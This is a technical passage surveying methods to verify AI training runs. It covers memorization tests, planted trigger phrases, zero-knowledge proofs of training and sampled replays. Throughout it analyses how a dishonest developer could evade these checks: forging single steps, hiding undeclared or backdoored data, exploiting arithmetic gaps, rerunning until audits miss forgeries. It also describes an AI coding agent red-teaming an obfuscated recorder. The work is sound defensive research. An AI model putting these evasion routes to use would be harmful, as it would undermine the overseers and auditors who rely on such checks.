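Pr[the verifier rejects (D, M, J, W*)] ≥ 1 − δ₂ for every false report with D ≠ D* that a prover could feasibly compute

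Here δ₁ limits the false alarm rate and δ₂ is the soundness error. The definition requires both to be much smaller than 1/2.

The second condition covers a prover who constructs a false dataset that really would lead to W*. To make this harder, Choi and colleagues derive the random seed of the run from the data. With H as a hash function and d₁ to d_a as the examples, the seed is

s = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(d_a), s_rand )

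where the values in the bracket are joined into one string and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the prover may choose, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public generators turn s into the starting weights and the order of the examples. The last examples in this order become the validation data, which the prover must leave out of training. The verifier can recompute all of this from the dataset, or even from the hashes of the examples alone.

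If the prover changes one character in one example, the starting weights and the order of all the examples change. The prover therefore has to choose its data before it knows what weights the model will have when it trains on each example, so it cannot tailor an example to push the weights in a chosen direction.

Trying other values of s_rand does not help the prover much. Suppose a run has 18 segments of equal length. A new order puts 20 given examples back into their old segments with a probability of about 1 in 10^25, and there are only about 4 billion values of s_rand. If a statistical test finds that the checkpoints match the declared order better than a random one, the prover is very unlikely to have found a second dataset with the same property.

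This argument treats the hash function as a random oracle. It also assumes that it is infeasible to find starting weights of the required form that lead to W* under a given data order. Choi and colleagues give reasons for this assumption but don't prove it. Like other methods that commit to data before training, this one doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. It also cannot stop a prover from training on a second, undeclared dataset alongside the first.

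### How a memorization test works

Replay can show whether a checkpoint follows from the declared data, but it takes as much computation as the original steps. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper indication. A language model does slightly better on text that it has just trained on than on comparable text that it has never seen. They measure this with a *memorization score*. For an example d and weights W,

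M(d, W) = average loss on the validation data − loss on d

Suppose the average validation loss stays at 3.20 while the model trains on a segment, and the loss on one of the segment's examples falls from 3.25 to 3.05. The example's score rises from −0.05 to 0.15, and this increase of 0.20 is its *memorization delta*. On average, the score is highest at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on the example, then declines as the model forgets it.

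For each segment, the verifier computes the average score of the declared data at several checkpoints. If the transcript is true, the score should peak at the checkpoint that ends the segment. If the prover invented that checkpoint, this peak is usually missing. The verifier needs only a small random sample of the examples and does not have to compute gradients.

The same deltas give an estimate of how much declared data the prover left out. The verifier finds the value below which the lowest 10% of the validation deltas fall, and counts what share of the declared examples fall below it too. Few examples that the model trained on should do so, while examples that the prover skipped should behave like validation data. The estimate is

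λ = share of declared examples below the cutoff / share of validation examples below the cutoff

For example, suppose that 1% of the examples the model trained on fall below the cutoff, and the prover skipped half of the segment. The share among the declared examples is then half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%, and λ is 55%. If the prover skipped nothing, λ is 10%, and if it skipped a twentieth, λ is 14.5%. λ is an upper bound on the fraction skipped, because some trained examples also fall below the cutoff. A low λ is therefore evidence that the prover skipped little, but if λ is high, the verifier has to replay the segment to find out whether the prover skipped anything.

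### What the tests caught and missed

Choi and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each, about 8.8 billion tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints of three Pythia language models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Pythia's developers released the exact order of the training data. The memorization effect appeared in both GPT-2 and Pythia, including when they trained GPT-2 on the same data twice. It was clearer in the largest of the three Pythia models than in the smallest. It seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

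With a sample of 1% of the data, the new tests take 1.3% as much computation as the training run, if evaluating an example takes a third as much as training on it. This figure excludes replays. The computation for the tests grows in proportion to the run, so for training that cost $100 million, the tests would cost about $1.3 million.

The tests detected a transcript that switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at that point, and the later checkpoints showed no lasting memorization of the data used before the switch. The tests also detected a transcript in which the checkpoints after the fifth were invented. Its validation losses looked normal, but the memorization peaks were missing on a 1% sample.

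In experiments with 20 random seeds, λ separated an honest segment from segments in which the prover had skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data. The upper bound was close to the true value for the honest segment.

Undeclared additions were much harder to find. In one segment, Choi and colleagues added either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more from a collection of computer code. The memorization test did not detect the additions, because the model had still trained on all the declared data and the verifier could not test data it did not know about. However, the additions caused an unusually large change in the weights, and a replay of that segment then confirmed that the record was false.

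A segment contains about 490 million tokens, so even the smaller addition was about 25 million tokens long, or over 180 books at roughly 30 books per four million tokens. Choi and colleagues say that their methods would not detect a modest addition confined to a few segments. The methods therefore cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. They could also miss small direct changes to the weights, and someone might defeat the tests by combining several kinds of false report, even if the tests catch each kind on its own.

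The paper describes its strategies as "not provably robust" and as an opening proposal, which fits the evidence. The experiments measure detection power for a handful of false reports on fairly small models, and they don't establish a value of δ₂. Liu and Sharma later compared the approach with their own system and also found that it does not reliably detect added data.

### Tests with a calculable error rate

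The false alarm rate of a memorization test has to come from experiments on honest runs. Some other tests don't need these experiments because they use random choices that are independent of any model that did not go through the training in question. Their null hypothesis is that the claimed training did not take place, which is the reverse of the null hypothesis in the earlier distributional tests. Statisticians call the probability of wrongly rejecting it the false alarm rate, but here the mistake favours the prover, since the verifier believes in training that never happened.

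vTune applies this idea to fine-tuning, in which a provider trains an existing model further on a customer's data. The customer mixes in a few made-up examples that teach the model to answer a secret trigger with a secret phrase. Later the customer enters the trigger and looks for the phrase.

Suppose the customer draws the phrase at random from a million equally likely ones. A model that never trained on these examples has at most a one-in-a-million chance of answering the trigger with the customer's phrase. With three independent triggers, the chance of three correct answers is at most 1 in 10^18. These bounds hold however the model works, as long as the phrases are random and the provider cannot learn them in some other way, such as by picking the planted examples out of the data.

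A correct answer therefore shows that the provider used the planted examples. If the provider could not tell them apart from the rest of the data, it plausibly trained on the rest too. But a provider could also pass after training for fewer steps than agreed, or on only part of the data, if that part included enough of the planted examples. A provider that trained on the full dataset and then on something else would also pass, as long as the model could still reproduce the phrases.

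*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), by Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, presents a test that uses the random order in which a developer shuffled the training data and does not need planted examples. Liu and Sharma explain that language models retain traces of the rough order in which they saw their data. Generally better performance on examples that came late in a certain run is therefore evidence that a model descends from that run.

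The verifier calculates the error rate by reshuffling the training examples. It measures how well the model's losses match the true order, and then how well they match, say, 999 random orders of the same examples. If the model is unrelated to the run, the true order is effectively another random order, so the chance that it matches best out of all 1,000 is 1 in 1,000. This is exact for any model and any dataset, provided that the developer shuffled at random. With more reshuffles, the verifier can establish smaller error rates.

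If the model passes, the verifier has good evidence that it came from the declared run, but not that the run is its whole history. A model whose developer later trained it on other data still carries traces of the original training order. This makes the test useful for recognising someone else's modified copy of a model, but it is a weakness for a verifier who wants to rule out undeclared training. Liu and Sharma point out that a model can carry a convincing sequence of traces from the declared data and still have been poisoned by undeclared data.

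## Training checked by cryptographic proof

A *zero-knowledge proof of training* covers every operation of the declared run without the verifier repeating any of them, and the developer can keep the weights and the data secret. A replay covers only the steps that the verifier repeats, and a memorization test depends on the traces that data happens to leave in a model.

### The relation behind a proof of training

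Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, write the statement as a relation between public and secret values. The public values are a commitment C_M to the model and a commitment C_D to the dataset. The secret values are the model M, the dataset D and two random numbers, r and ρ. The relation holds if all three of these equations are true:

C_M = Com(M; r)

C_D = Com(D; ρ)

M = Train(D)

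The prover mixes the random numbers into the commitments so that nobody can confirm a guess about the data by computing the guess's commitment and comparing the two. Train is a public program that fixes the architecture, update rule, learning rate and number of steps. For a neural network, it also needs a random seed.

The proof has to show that the prover knows M and D, a property called *knowledge soundness*. Showing that they exist would not be enough, because in many commitment schemes any commitment fits any model for some value of r. Suitable secret values therefore exist even if the prover never trained anything.

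If the developer also trained on one undeclared batch, M will almost certainly differ from Train(D), and the proof will fail, as it would for invented weights. However, the relation does not restrict what D contains, and the commitment hides D. To show that D excludes certain books, the prover must add a second proof about the data behind C_D. Melissaris and colleagues mention excluding copyrighted material as one use for combining the two proofs.

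The prover should not choose the seed alone, because it could then bias the model while running every step correctly, as with the undetectable backdoors. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for proofs of training.

### One training step as equations

To prove that M = Train(D), the prover turns each training step into equations between whole numbers, using fixed-point arithmetic, and proves that they hold. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) does this for networks whose layers alternate between a matrix product and ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0.

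For example, a tiny network might have one input, two hidden units and one output. If the input is 2 and the hidden weights are 1 and −1, the forward pass starts by multiplying them to give the hidden units z = (2, −2). ReLU turns this into a = (2, 0). With output weights of 3 and 5, the output is 3·2 + 5·0 = 6.

Suppose the correct output was 4. The backward pass starts from the error, 6 − 4 = 2. Multiplying the error by a gives the gradient for the output weights, (4, 0). Multiplying the error by the output weights gives the gradient at the hidden units, (6, 10). ReLU passes a gradient only where z was positive, which leaves (6, 0). Multiplying this by the input gives the gradient for the hidden weights, (12, 0).

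To update the weights, the program multiplies each gradient by the learning rate, 0.01, and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. The hidden weights become 0.88 and −1, and the output weights become 2.96 and 5. The network's output is now about 5.2, which is closer to 4.

In a real network, most of these multiplications are products of large matrices. Each layer except the first needs three per step, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and sum-check can verify all of them. ReLU is harder, because no short formula of additions and multiplications computes it. Sun and colleagues have the prover commit to two extra values for each hidden unit, the absolute value |z| and a sign S, which is 1 if z is positive or zero and 0 if it is negative. Three equations then describe ReLU in both directions, where g_a is the gradient that arrives from above and g_z the one that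 continues downwards:

z = |z| · (2S − 1)

a = |z| · S

g_z = g_a · S

For the second hidden unit, |z| is 2 and S is 0. The equations give the correct values, z = −2, a = 0 and g_z = 0. The verifier can check all three equations at once by drawing a random number r, multiplying the second equation by r and the third by r², and adding the results to the first. If any of the three is false, the combined equation holds for at most two values of r.

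The proof must also show that S is 0 or 1 and that |z| is not negative. Otherwise, the prover could claim that |z| is −2 and S is 1 for the second unit. All three equations would hold, but a would be −2, as if the network had no ReLU there.

### Lookup tables and range checks

Language models use functions that are harder to prove than ReLU. The best known is softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by computing exponentials. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also known as VeriLoRA, uses lookup tables to prove such functions. A public table lists every allowed input with its rounded output, and the prover shows that each input–output pair in the secret computation is in the table. The verifier has to know that the table is right, because whoever chooses it determines which function is proved.

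The prover does this by counting. Suppose the table contains the entries 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the secret values are 1, 1 and 3. The prover commits to the values and to how often each entry occurs, which is 0, 2, 0 and 1 times. The verifier then draws a random β, and the prover shows that

1/(β+1) + 1/(β+1) + 1/(β+3) = 0/β + 2/(β+1) + 0/(β+2) + 1/(β+3)

If one of the secret values were 7, the left side would contain 1/(β+7). The two sides would then be equal for at most a handful of values of β, whatever counts the prover had committed to. Both sides are sums, so sum-check can verify them without revealing the values. For a table of pairs, the prover first merges each input x and output y into a single number x + r·y, where r is another random number.

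Softmax inputs in zkLoRA can take about 2^64 values, far too many for one table. Liao and colleagues split each input into five digits and use a table of 65,536 entries for each digit. This works because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. For example, e^−347 is e^−300 · e^−40 · e^−7, so three tables of ten entries each can replace one table of a thousand.

Arithmetic in a finite field gives a prover further ways to cheat. Suppose a step divides 7 by 2 and rounds down. The correct answer is 3 with remainder 1, and the proof confirms that 3·2 + 1 = 7. But 54·2 + 0 = 108, which also equals 7 modulo 101, so the prover could claim that the answer is 54. The proof has to limit the quotient to 50 so that the product cannot wrap around.

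Melissaris and colleagues found gaps of this sort in earlier proof systems for machine learning. In one system, a prover could reverse the result of a comparison by adding the field's modulus to a number, and so certify a decision tree that the training algorithm would not have produced. A prover who knows of such a gap can use it every time, however small the stated soundness error, because the all-or-nothing guarantee applies to the equations, which people can write incorrectly.

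### Joining many steps

Proving each training step separately would leave the verifier with a million proofs to check. Sun and colleagues reduce the number by proving many steps together. The prover has already committed to the matrices on both sides of every ReLU, so it can prove the equations for different layers and steps in any order or all at once. For example, it can stack a thousand matrix products of the same shape into one large array, then use sum-check to reduce the claim about all of them to a claim about one random combination. The proof still enforces the order of training, because the weights that one step produces are the same committed numbers that the next step uses.

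Sun and colleagues measured the effect of stacking on a network with 10 million weights, using one A100 GPU and batches of 64 images. Each step took 49 seconds to prove and 46 seconds to verify without stacking, but only 0.86 and 0.19 seconds when they stacked 1,024 steps. Stacking more steps requires the prover to store more intermediate states, up to every checkpoint of the run. In stacks of 1,024, a million steps would take about ten days to prove and more than two days to verify.

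Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, use recursion instead. In their system, Kaizen, the proof for step i shows that step i was correct and that the proof for step i − 1 would pass verification. The earlier proof shows the same about the step before it, so the verifier only has to check the last proof. That proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the number of steps. The prover doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train.

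The security of recursive proofs depends on an additional assumption. Verifying a non-interactive proof requires recomputing its hashes, so each proof in the chain is about a computation that includes the proof system's own hash function. Security theorems that treat the hash function as a random oracle do not apply here, because an oracle has no program that a proof could describe. The 2025 attack on Fiat–Shamir also relied on a computation that contained the hash function, but this does not mean that recursive proofs of training are broken.

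A short proof does not necessarily keep data secret, but Allen and colleagues note that people who work on blockchains often call short proofs "zero-knowledge" either way.

### What the proofs cost

One of the first practical systems, from 2023, covers logistic regression, a simple method that fits one weight per feature. In *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, Garg, Goel and colleagues reason that a verifier checks a model's training only once, so a slower check and a longer proof are acceptable if they make proving faster. With 250,000 records and one processor thread, training took 2–3 seconds and the main phase of proving took about an hour. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Policharla (2024) puts the overhead at about 4,000 times relative to training.

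The table compares this system with four others. Liao and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, used one A100 GPU. Melissaris and colleagues ran the prover and the verifier on ordinary cloud servers, using one thread for each.

| System | Training covered | Proving time | Verification time | Data for the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,024 features | About 1 hour per run | A few minutes per run | Under 10% of the dataset's size |
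| zkDL, by Sun and colleagues | Simple network, 10 million weights, 64 images per step | 0.86 s per step | 0.19 s per step | 8.7 kB per step |
| Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11 image classifier, 10 million weights, 16 images per step | 15 min per step | 0.13 s per run | 1.63 MB per run |
| zkLoRA, by Liao and colleagues | Fine-tuning of OPT-13B, 13 billion weights, 1 text per step | 249 s per step, plus 554 s for commitments | 3.73 s per step | At least 233 MB per step |
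| ZKBoost, by Melissaris and colleagues | 100 decision trees | 19–53 min per run | The same, since both parties take part throughout | 52–154 GB per run |

At Kaizen's rate, a million steps would take 15 million minutes, or about 28 years. Even the 78,000 steps of the small image classifiers in the proof-of-learning experiments would take over two years. Using more machines could shorten the wait but would not reduce the total computation. The model used to time Kaizen is also tiny by current standards, about 1/40,000 the size of one with 405 billion weights.

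zkDL needs about a thousandth of Kaizen's time per step for a network with the same number of weights, but the two networks require very different amounts of work. VGG-11 is a convolutional network, which applies each weight at many positions in an image, whereas the network in zkDL uses each weight once per image. Kaizen also spends part of its time on recursion, which saves the verifier days of work on a long run.

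The newest systems can prove training steps for much larger models, but proving long runs still takes too long to be practical. zkLoRA proves fine-tuning by low-rank adaptation, a common method for language models. This method keeps the original weights fixed and trains only pairs of thin matrices, whose products are added to some of the model's large weight matrices. The proof must still cover the forward and backward passes through the whole model, because the gradients pass through the fixed weights. Proving one step on OPT-13B takes about 13 minutes, including commitments, which is close to Kaizen's time for a model 1,300 times as large. At this rate, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take a little over nine days, and a million steps would take about 25 years. These measurements used a single training text per step, while practical runs usually use more.

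ZKBoost covers XGBoost, which companies often use on tables of data, for example to detect fraud. Its proving time grows in proportion to the number of trees and depends little on the number of records, so small datasets take a lot of resources for their size. The smallest dataset in the experiments has 569 records of 30 measurements, yet the prover and verifier exchanged 52 GB, or about 3 MB per measurement. This much communication is justified only if the data is too sensitive to show to anyone, since a verifier who could see it would simply repeat the training. The protocol is interactive, so it convinces only the verifier who took part.

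### Proofs of process and proofs of outcome

ZKBoost checks XGBoost training by working from the finished trees instead of retracing the training in order. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones, and at every branch it picks the split that reduces the error most. The prover runs every record through the finished trees and shows that each split was the best one available. Melissaris and colleagues prove that a model passes this check if and only if the training algorithm would have produced it.

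A finished decision tree can be checked split by split against the data, but no known condition on a deep network's final weights singles out one run of gradient descent. To prove how the network was trained, the prover therefore has to go through the training steps, and the work grows with the number of steps.

A *proof of process* shows that the declared training produced the model. A *proof of outcome* shows that the finished model has some property, such as a low error on certain test questions, regardless of how the developer trained it. Many verifiers care more about the result than about the training steps, and the computation needed for a proof of outcome does not depend on the length of the training run.

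### Committing to the weights before the test

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, present a proof of outcome for language models. The protocol has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses test sequences and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on them, reports the score, and proves that the committed weights produce this score on these sequences.

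The order matters because a developer who knew the test sequences in advance could train on them. The scoring rule might measure the model's average loss, the difference between its losses on two groups of texts, or how reliably it refuses harmful requests.

The proof covers only the forward pass. As in the circuit proofs of Das and colleagues, sum-check reduces the claim about the score, layer by layer, to a claim about the input, which here consists of test sequences that the auditor knows. This process also produces claims about the weights, which the developer proves by opening the commitment at the required points. As in most such systems, the proof uses a fixed-point copy of the weights, so the score is for that copy.

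Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41–59 seconds on an A100 GPU for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, using test sequences of 512 tokens. Verification takes less than half a second, and the proofs are 17–20 MiB long. Committing to the weights takes another 138–206 seconds, but this is done only once per model. For a model with 13 billion weights, they estimate a proving time of 131 seconds.

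Liang and colleagues estimated these times without running complete proofs. They timed the main operations separately on synthetic data of the right dimensions, then added up the results according to how often each model uses each operation. For some nonlinear operations, they interpolated between times measured at other sizes. The totals leave out the time needed to combine the parts into one proof that hides the weights, so a full proof may take longer.

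zkLLMPoT compares these times with Kaizen's and concludes that its system certifies a much larger model in less time than earlier systems need to prove one training step. The comparison is numerically correct, but the systems prove different things. Although "PoT" stands for "proof of training", zkLLMPoT cannot distinguish a developer who trained a model from one who copied it.

### From a proven score to general behaviour

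Liang and colleagues calculate that the proof of the score has a soundness error of about 2^−127, whether the developer changes only the last digit of the loss or makes up the whole number.

The test sequences are only a sample, and an auditor usually wants to know how the model behaves on other inputs too. Suppose the auditor draws 299 prompts at random from a large collection, and the developer proves that the model handles all of them correctly. A model that fails on 1% of the collection would still pass with a probability of 4.95%, by the same formula as for spot checks of training steps. This uncertainty comes from the prompts that the auditor did not draw, and the cryptographic error adds practically nothing to it, so a stronger proof system would not help.

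Testing more prompts reduces the uncertainty but takes more proving time. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 18,400 random prompts are enough to estimate a model's success rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Liang and colleagues give a proving time of 53 seconds for a 1.1-billion-weight Llama model. At that speed, separate proofs would take about 11 days for all 18,400 prompts and about four and a half hours for the 299.

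The result also applies only to the collection from which the auditor drew the prompts. Liang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised its loss on the kind of text it was originally trained on, from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor who tested only biomedical text would have a correct proof that the model improved, but would not see that it got worse on the original kind of text. If the auditor picks the prompts by hand rather than at random, the result no longer supports a statistical conclusion even about the collection.

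### Showing that a model is nearly as good as possible

A customer cannot judge from a score alone whether the provider did a good job, because an error rate of 6% may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, 2021) studies how a verifier can check that a model is nearly as good as the best one in a given class.

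Let L(h) be the probability that a model h gives the wrong answer on a random example, and let L* be the lowest such probability that any model in the class can reach. The verifier has access to some random examples of its own. With an honest prover, it should accept a model with

L(h) ≤ L* + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. Whatever a dishonest prover does, the verifier should accept a model that violates this inequality with probability at most δ.

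The verifier can easily estimate L(h) by trying h on its examples. Estimating L* is harder because it depends on every model in the class, but the prover can sometimes supply evidence about all of them at once. Suppose the examples are points on a line with labels 0 or 1, and each model in the class predicts 1 for every point to the right of some threshold. The prover claims that 5% of all examples are 1s to the left of 3, and another 5% are 0s to the right of 4. A threshold above 3 gets all of those 1s wrong, and a threshold at 3 or below gets all of those 0s wrong, so every threshold has an error of at least 5%. If the prover's own model has an error of 6%, it is within one percentage point of the best in the class. To check this, the verifier only has to estimate three percentages from its examples.

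For a class that combines d such threshold problems, the 2021 paper shows that the number of examples needed grows roughly with √d for verification and with d for learning a good model. If d is 10,000, verification takes on the order of a hundred times fewer examples, ignoring constant factors. A second protocol covers functions that consist mostly of a few simple patterns. Its prover needs the correct answers for inputs of its own choosing, but its verifier needs only random examples. The paper also describes a class for which verification takes nearly as many examples as learning. None of these protocols handles deep networks.

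Tan and colleagues prove a related property on the committed training data, for models whose loss has a single lowest point, such as logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large weights. They bound the distance between the developer's weights and the best possible ones. A simple fact shows why this can be done without following the training. If the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, then

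distance to the best weights ≤ length of the gradient / μ

With μ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 0.001, the weights are at most 0.01 away from the optimum, however many steps the developer took to reach them. The loss of a deep network has many low points and flat regions, so a small gradient doesn't guarantee that the weights are near the optimum.

The verifier learns nothing about how a nearly optimal model was produced. The prover may have trained it as agreed, copied it or trained it on forbidden data. A nearly optimal model can also contain a backdoor, because a backdoor that acts on one input in a million raises the error rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points, far less than an ε of one percentage point.

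## Proofs and replays demanded for randomly chosen steps

At the speed of current proof systems, proving every step of a large training run would take decades. Several designs therefore make the prover record every step, but prove or repeat only a few. They share three stages:

1. The prover commits to every step, including the state before it, the batch and the state after it.
2. Once the prover can no longer change the record, a random draw selects some of the steps.
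3. For each selected step, the prover supplies a cryptographic proof, or someone replays the step and compares the results.

If the proof of a selected step has a soundness error of 2^−128, the prover has practically no chance of getting even one wrong multiplication in that step accepted. The guarantee for the whole run is still statistical, because it depends on which steps are drawn. If the prover forged 1% of the steps, 299 steps are drawn, and the replay misses half of all forged steps, the prover escapes 22% of the time. A perfect check reduces this to 4.95%, and a proof with an error of 2^−128 gives the same figure to more than 30 decimal places. Reducing it further requires drawing more steps rather than using a stronger proof.

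Proofs still have advantages over replays. They need no tolerance for noise if they cover the arithmetic that the chips carried out, and the verifier doesn't need the prover's data, weights or type of chip.

### A signed record with occasional replays

In September 2026, Liu and Sharma published a system of this kind, which they tested on language models with up to 2 billion weights. A recording program runs next to the training program on the prover's own machines. For every step, it saves short fingerprints of the batch and of the weights and optimizer state before and after the step. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous entry and a signature the recorder makes with a single-use key, so the prover cannot remove or reorder entries later.

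After the fingerprints are in the record, a hash of the entry determines whether the recorder replays the step. The recorder replayed 1% of steps in the main experiments. It also measures the size of the training program, because a developer could otherwise hide undeclared training data in the code.

The fingerprint of the weights, called a sketch, has to be fast enough to compute at every step. The recorder multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix of random numbers and hashes the much smaller result. For example, if a row of the weight matrix is (1, 2) and the narrow matrix has a single column, (0.6, 0.8), the sketch of the row is 0.6·1 + 0.8·2 = 2.2. Changing either weight alone would change this number, so to keep it at 2.2, the prover has to change both weights in the right proportion, for instance to (1.8, 1.4). With l columns, a change that leaves the sketch intact must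 alter at least l + 1 weights in the same row.

A replay compares the full optimizer state, a sketch of the weights, and one randomly chosen weight. It therefore detects any change to the optimizer state and any change to the weights that alters their sketch. It detects other changes to the weights only if the prover altered the randomly chosen weight.

The soundness theorem covers this worst case. If a run has k invalid steps, the verifier accepts it with probability at most

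(1 − p·g/n)^k

plus a negligible term for broken cryptography. Here p is the probability of replaying a step, n the number of weights, and g the smallest number of weights that a change must alter to avoid the sketch. For a model with 2 billion weights, sketches with 99 columns and p = 1%, g is 100 and p·g/n is 5 in 10 billion. The following table compares this guarantee with the detection power against a prover whose forged steps all fail when replayed:

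| Invalid steps | Chance of detection if every replay exposes the forgery | Chance of detection that the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.00000005% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.000005% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.00005% |
| 1,000,000 | practically certain | 0.05% |

For large models, the theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing. The changes that weaken the guarantee this much are very small, affecting 100 weights out of 2 billion per step. They may be harmless, but nobody has proved this, and a prover could let them add up over many steps.

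The case for using the system in practice therefore depends on experiments. Liu and Sharma inserted, replaced and removed training sequences, and the system caught nearly every attempt that involved enough text to poison a model. However, they spread the tampering evenly over the run, so it affected many steps. A prover who puts all the forbidden text into one step has a 99% chance of escaping detection, even if replaying that step would certainly expose the text.

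They also tried to retrain a model with 100 million weights so that it behaved differently on chosen sequences without changing its sketch. Every model they report from this experiment had a detectably different sketch. This is encouraging, but the experiment covers one family of attacks on a small model.

A prover might also repeat the whole run until the draws miss every forged step. The protocol counts an abandoned run as a rejection. Liu and Sharma say that at a replay rate of 1%, this attack would take about 100 full training runs on average. That figure is right for a prover who forged about 458 steps, but one who forged a single step would need only 1.01 runs on average.

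The record also contains a hash of every stretch of a fixed number of tokens, so a verifier can look up whether a passage occurred in a declared batch. If the lookup finds no match, the passage was not in the declared data word for word. The prover could still have trained on a version with a token changed in every stretch, or on the passage itself in a forged step.

### Trusting a program on the prover's computer

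For a model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, the system lengthened each training step by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. Most of the added time is spent copying the optimizer state to ordinary memory and writing the record. The verifier can check the record on a single processor core because the recorder has already done the replays on the prover's chips. The verifier relies on the recorder's report of those replays.

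In the version that Liu and Sharma analyse mathematically, the recorder's work comes with a proof from a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, a system that can prove that a program ran correctly. The measured version uses an obfuscated program instead, whose code and keys are disguised to make them hard to extract. Liu and Sharma assume that the prover cannot imitate, copy or alter this program, even though it runs on the prover's own computer.

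If the assumption fails, the rest of the protocol fails too. A prover that extracted the keys could sign a record of replays that never happened. It could also predict which steps the recorder would replay and cheat only in the others. The theorem also assumes that the recorder stops the prover from swapping the weights between steps.

To test the disguise, Liu and Sharma gave a copy of the system to Kimi K3, an AI model working as a coding agent. After eight hours, it had not produced a valid false record. Liu and Sharma call this minimal testing, say they did not do a full professional audit, and do not claim that the disguise is completely secure. The disguise may be good enough for a public leaderboard of research models, one of the uses they propose. But an eight-hour attempt by one AI agent is weak evidence that it would withstand a company or government with a strong reason to cheat.

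### Sampled proofs with a witness on the network

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design, not yet built, that replaces the trusted recorder with cryptographic proofs and independent observation of the network. Before training, the prover publishes one commitment to the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. It then proves one complete step on a batch the verifier selects, to show that its machines can run the declared procedure.

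During training, the chips hash six intermediate results per layer at every step and add the hashes to a public chain. Devices on the cables between machines also hash the traffic. Without this second set of hashes, the prover could publish a consistent record of an invented run while its chips trained something else. The verifier owns the devices in the stronger version, while the weaker version relies on signed software running on the prover's network cards. Neither version can observe traffic inside a machine.

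The verifier commits to a secret random number before training and reveals it only after signing off on the finished chain. This number determines which steps the prover must replay. For each one, the prover loads the stored weights, runs the step again, and proves that the results agree with the published hashes and the observed traffic.

The prover must keep the weights until the steps to check are drawn. For a model with 405 billion weights, storing the states takes 81 TB for 100 steps and 81,000 TB for a full run of 100,000 steps. To store less, the prover can recompute old states from checkpoints, or steps can be drawn separately for each stretch of training before the prover deletes its states. If the prover cannot answer, the verifier must reject the run. Otherwise, a prover could claim to have lost the files whenever the draw selected a forged step.

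Even within a single step, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues check only 4,605 random entries per matrix product, because proving every entry would take about 174 years at the speed they assume for 1,024 GPUs. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10^−20. But a typical product in a 405-billion-weight model has about 33.6 million entries, and if only one is wrong, the chance of finding it is about 1 in 7,300.

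Leaving out the cryptographic terms, their bound for the probability of accepting a false run is

(1 − a)^K + K·[(1 − b)^L + L·M·(1 − c)^E]

where a is the fraction of corrupted steps, b the fraction of corrupted layers within such a step, and c the fraction of corrupted entries within a product. The verifier checks K steps, L layers per step, M products per layer and E entries per product. With K = 1,000 and a = 1%, the first term is about 4.3 in 100,000, which they identify as the largest term at their working settings. They acknowledge that a single, carefully placed bad step would escape much more often. If the verifier draws 1,000 steps out of a million, it catches such a step only 0.1% of the time.

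### What the designers measured and what they estimated

The headline claim is that this design would add only a few percent to the cost of training. The figures behind it have very different kinds of support:

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% more time | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% more time | Estimated for an optimised program; an unoptimised one added 1.6–3.3% |
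| Proof of one full step, 405 billion weights | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
| Proofs for a whole audit | About $326,000 | Calculated for a suggested mix of challenges |
| Time until a working prototype | About 36 months | Forecast |

The proving speed is the least reliable of these numbers. It comes from a general benchmark, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that it may be optimistic for floating-point arithmetic. Their figure of 90 equations for each multiplication and addition could be anything from 50 to 150. They add that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in its original floating-point arithmetic. If there were a fundamental obstacle to doing so, they would have to redesign the protocol. The current design covers only ordinary pre-training of dense models, not reinforcement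 learning or models that send each token to a few selected parts of the network.

The low cost and the low error probability also come from different audits. The $326,000 audit costs about 0.33% of a $100 million training budget and includes 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or more layers, and only ten checks of full steps. The error probability of 4.3 in 100,000 requires 1,000 full-step checks, which would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the budget.

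The lighter audit may still work well if the prover corrupted most of the operations in each bad step. But a bad step can contain just one false operation, with the rest computed correctly given its result. One step of the 405-billion-weight model has 2,646 large matrix products, including those for the gradients. If 1% of the steps each contain one fabricated product and the challenges are random, the lighter audit finds a fabricated product only about 17% of the time.

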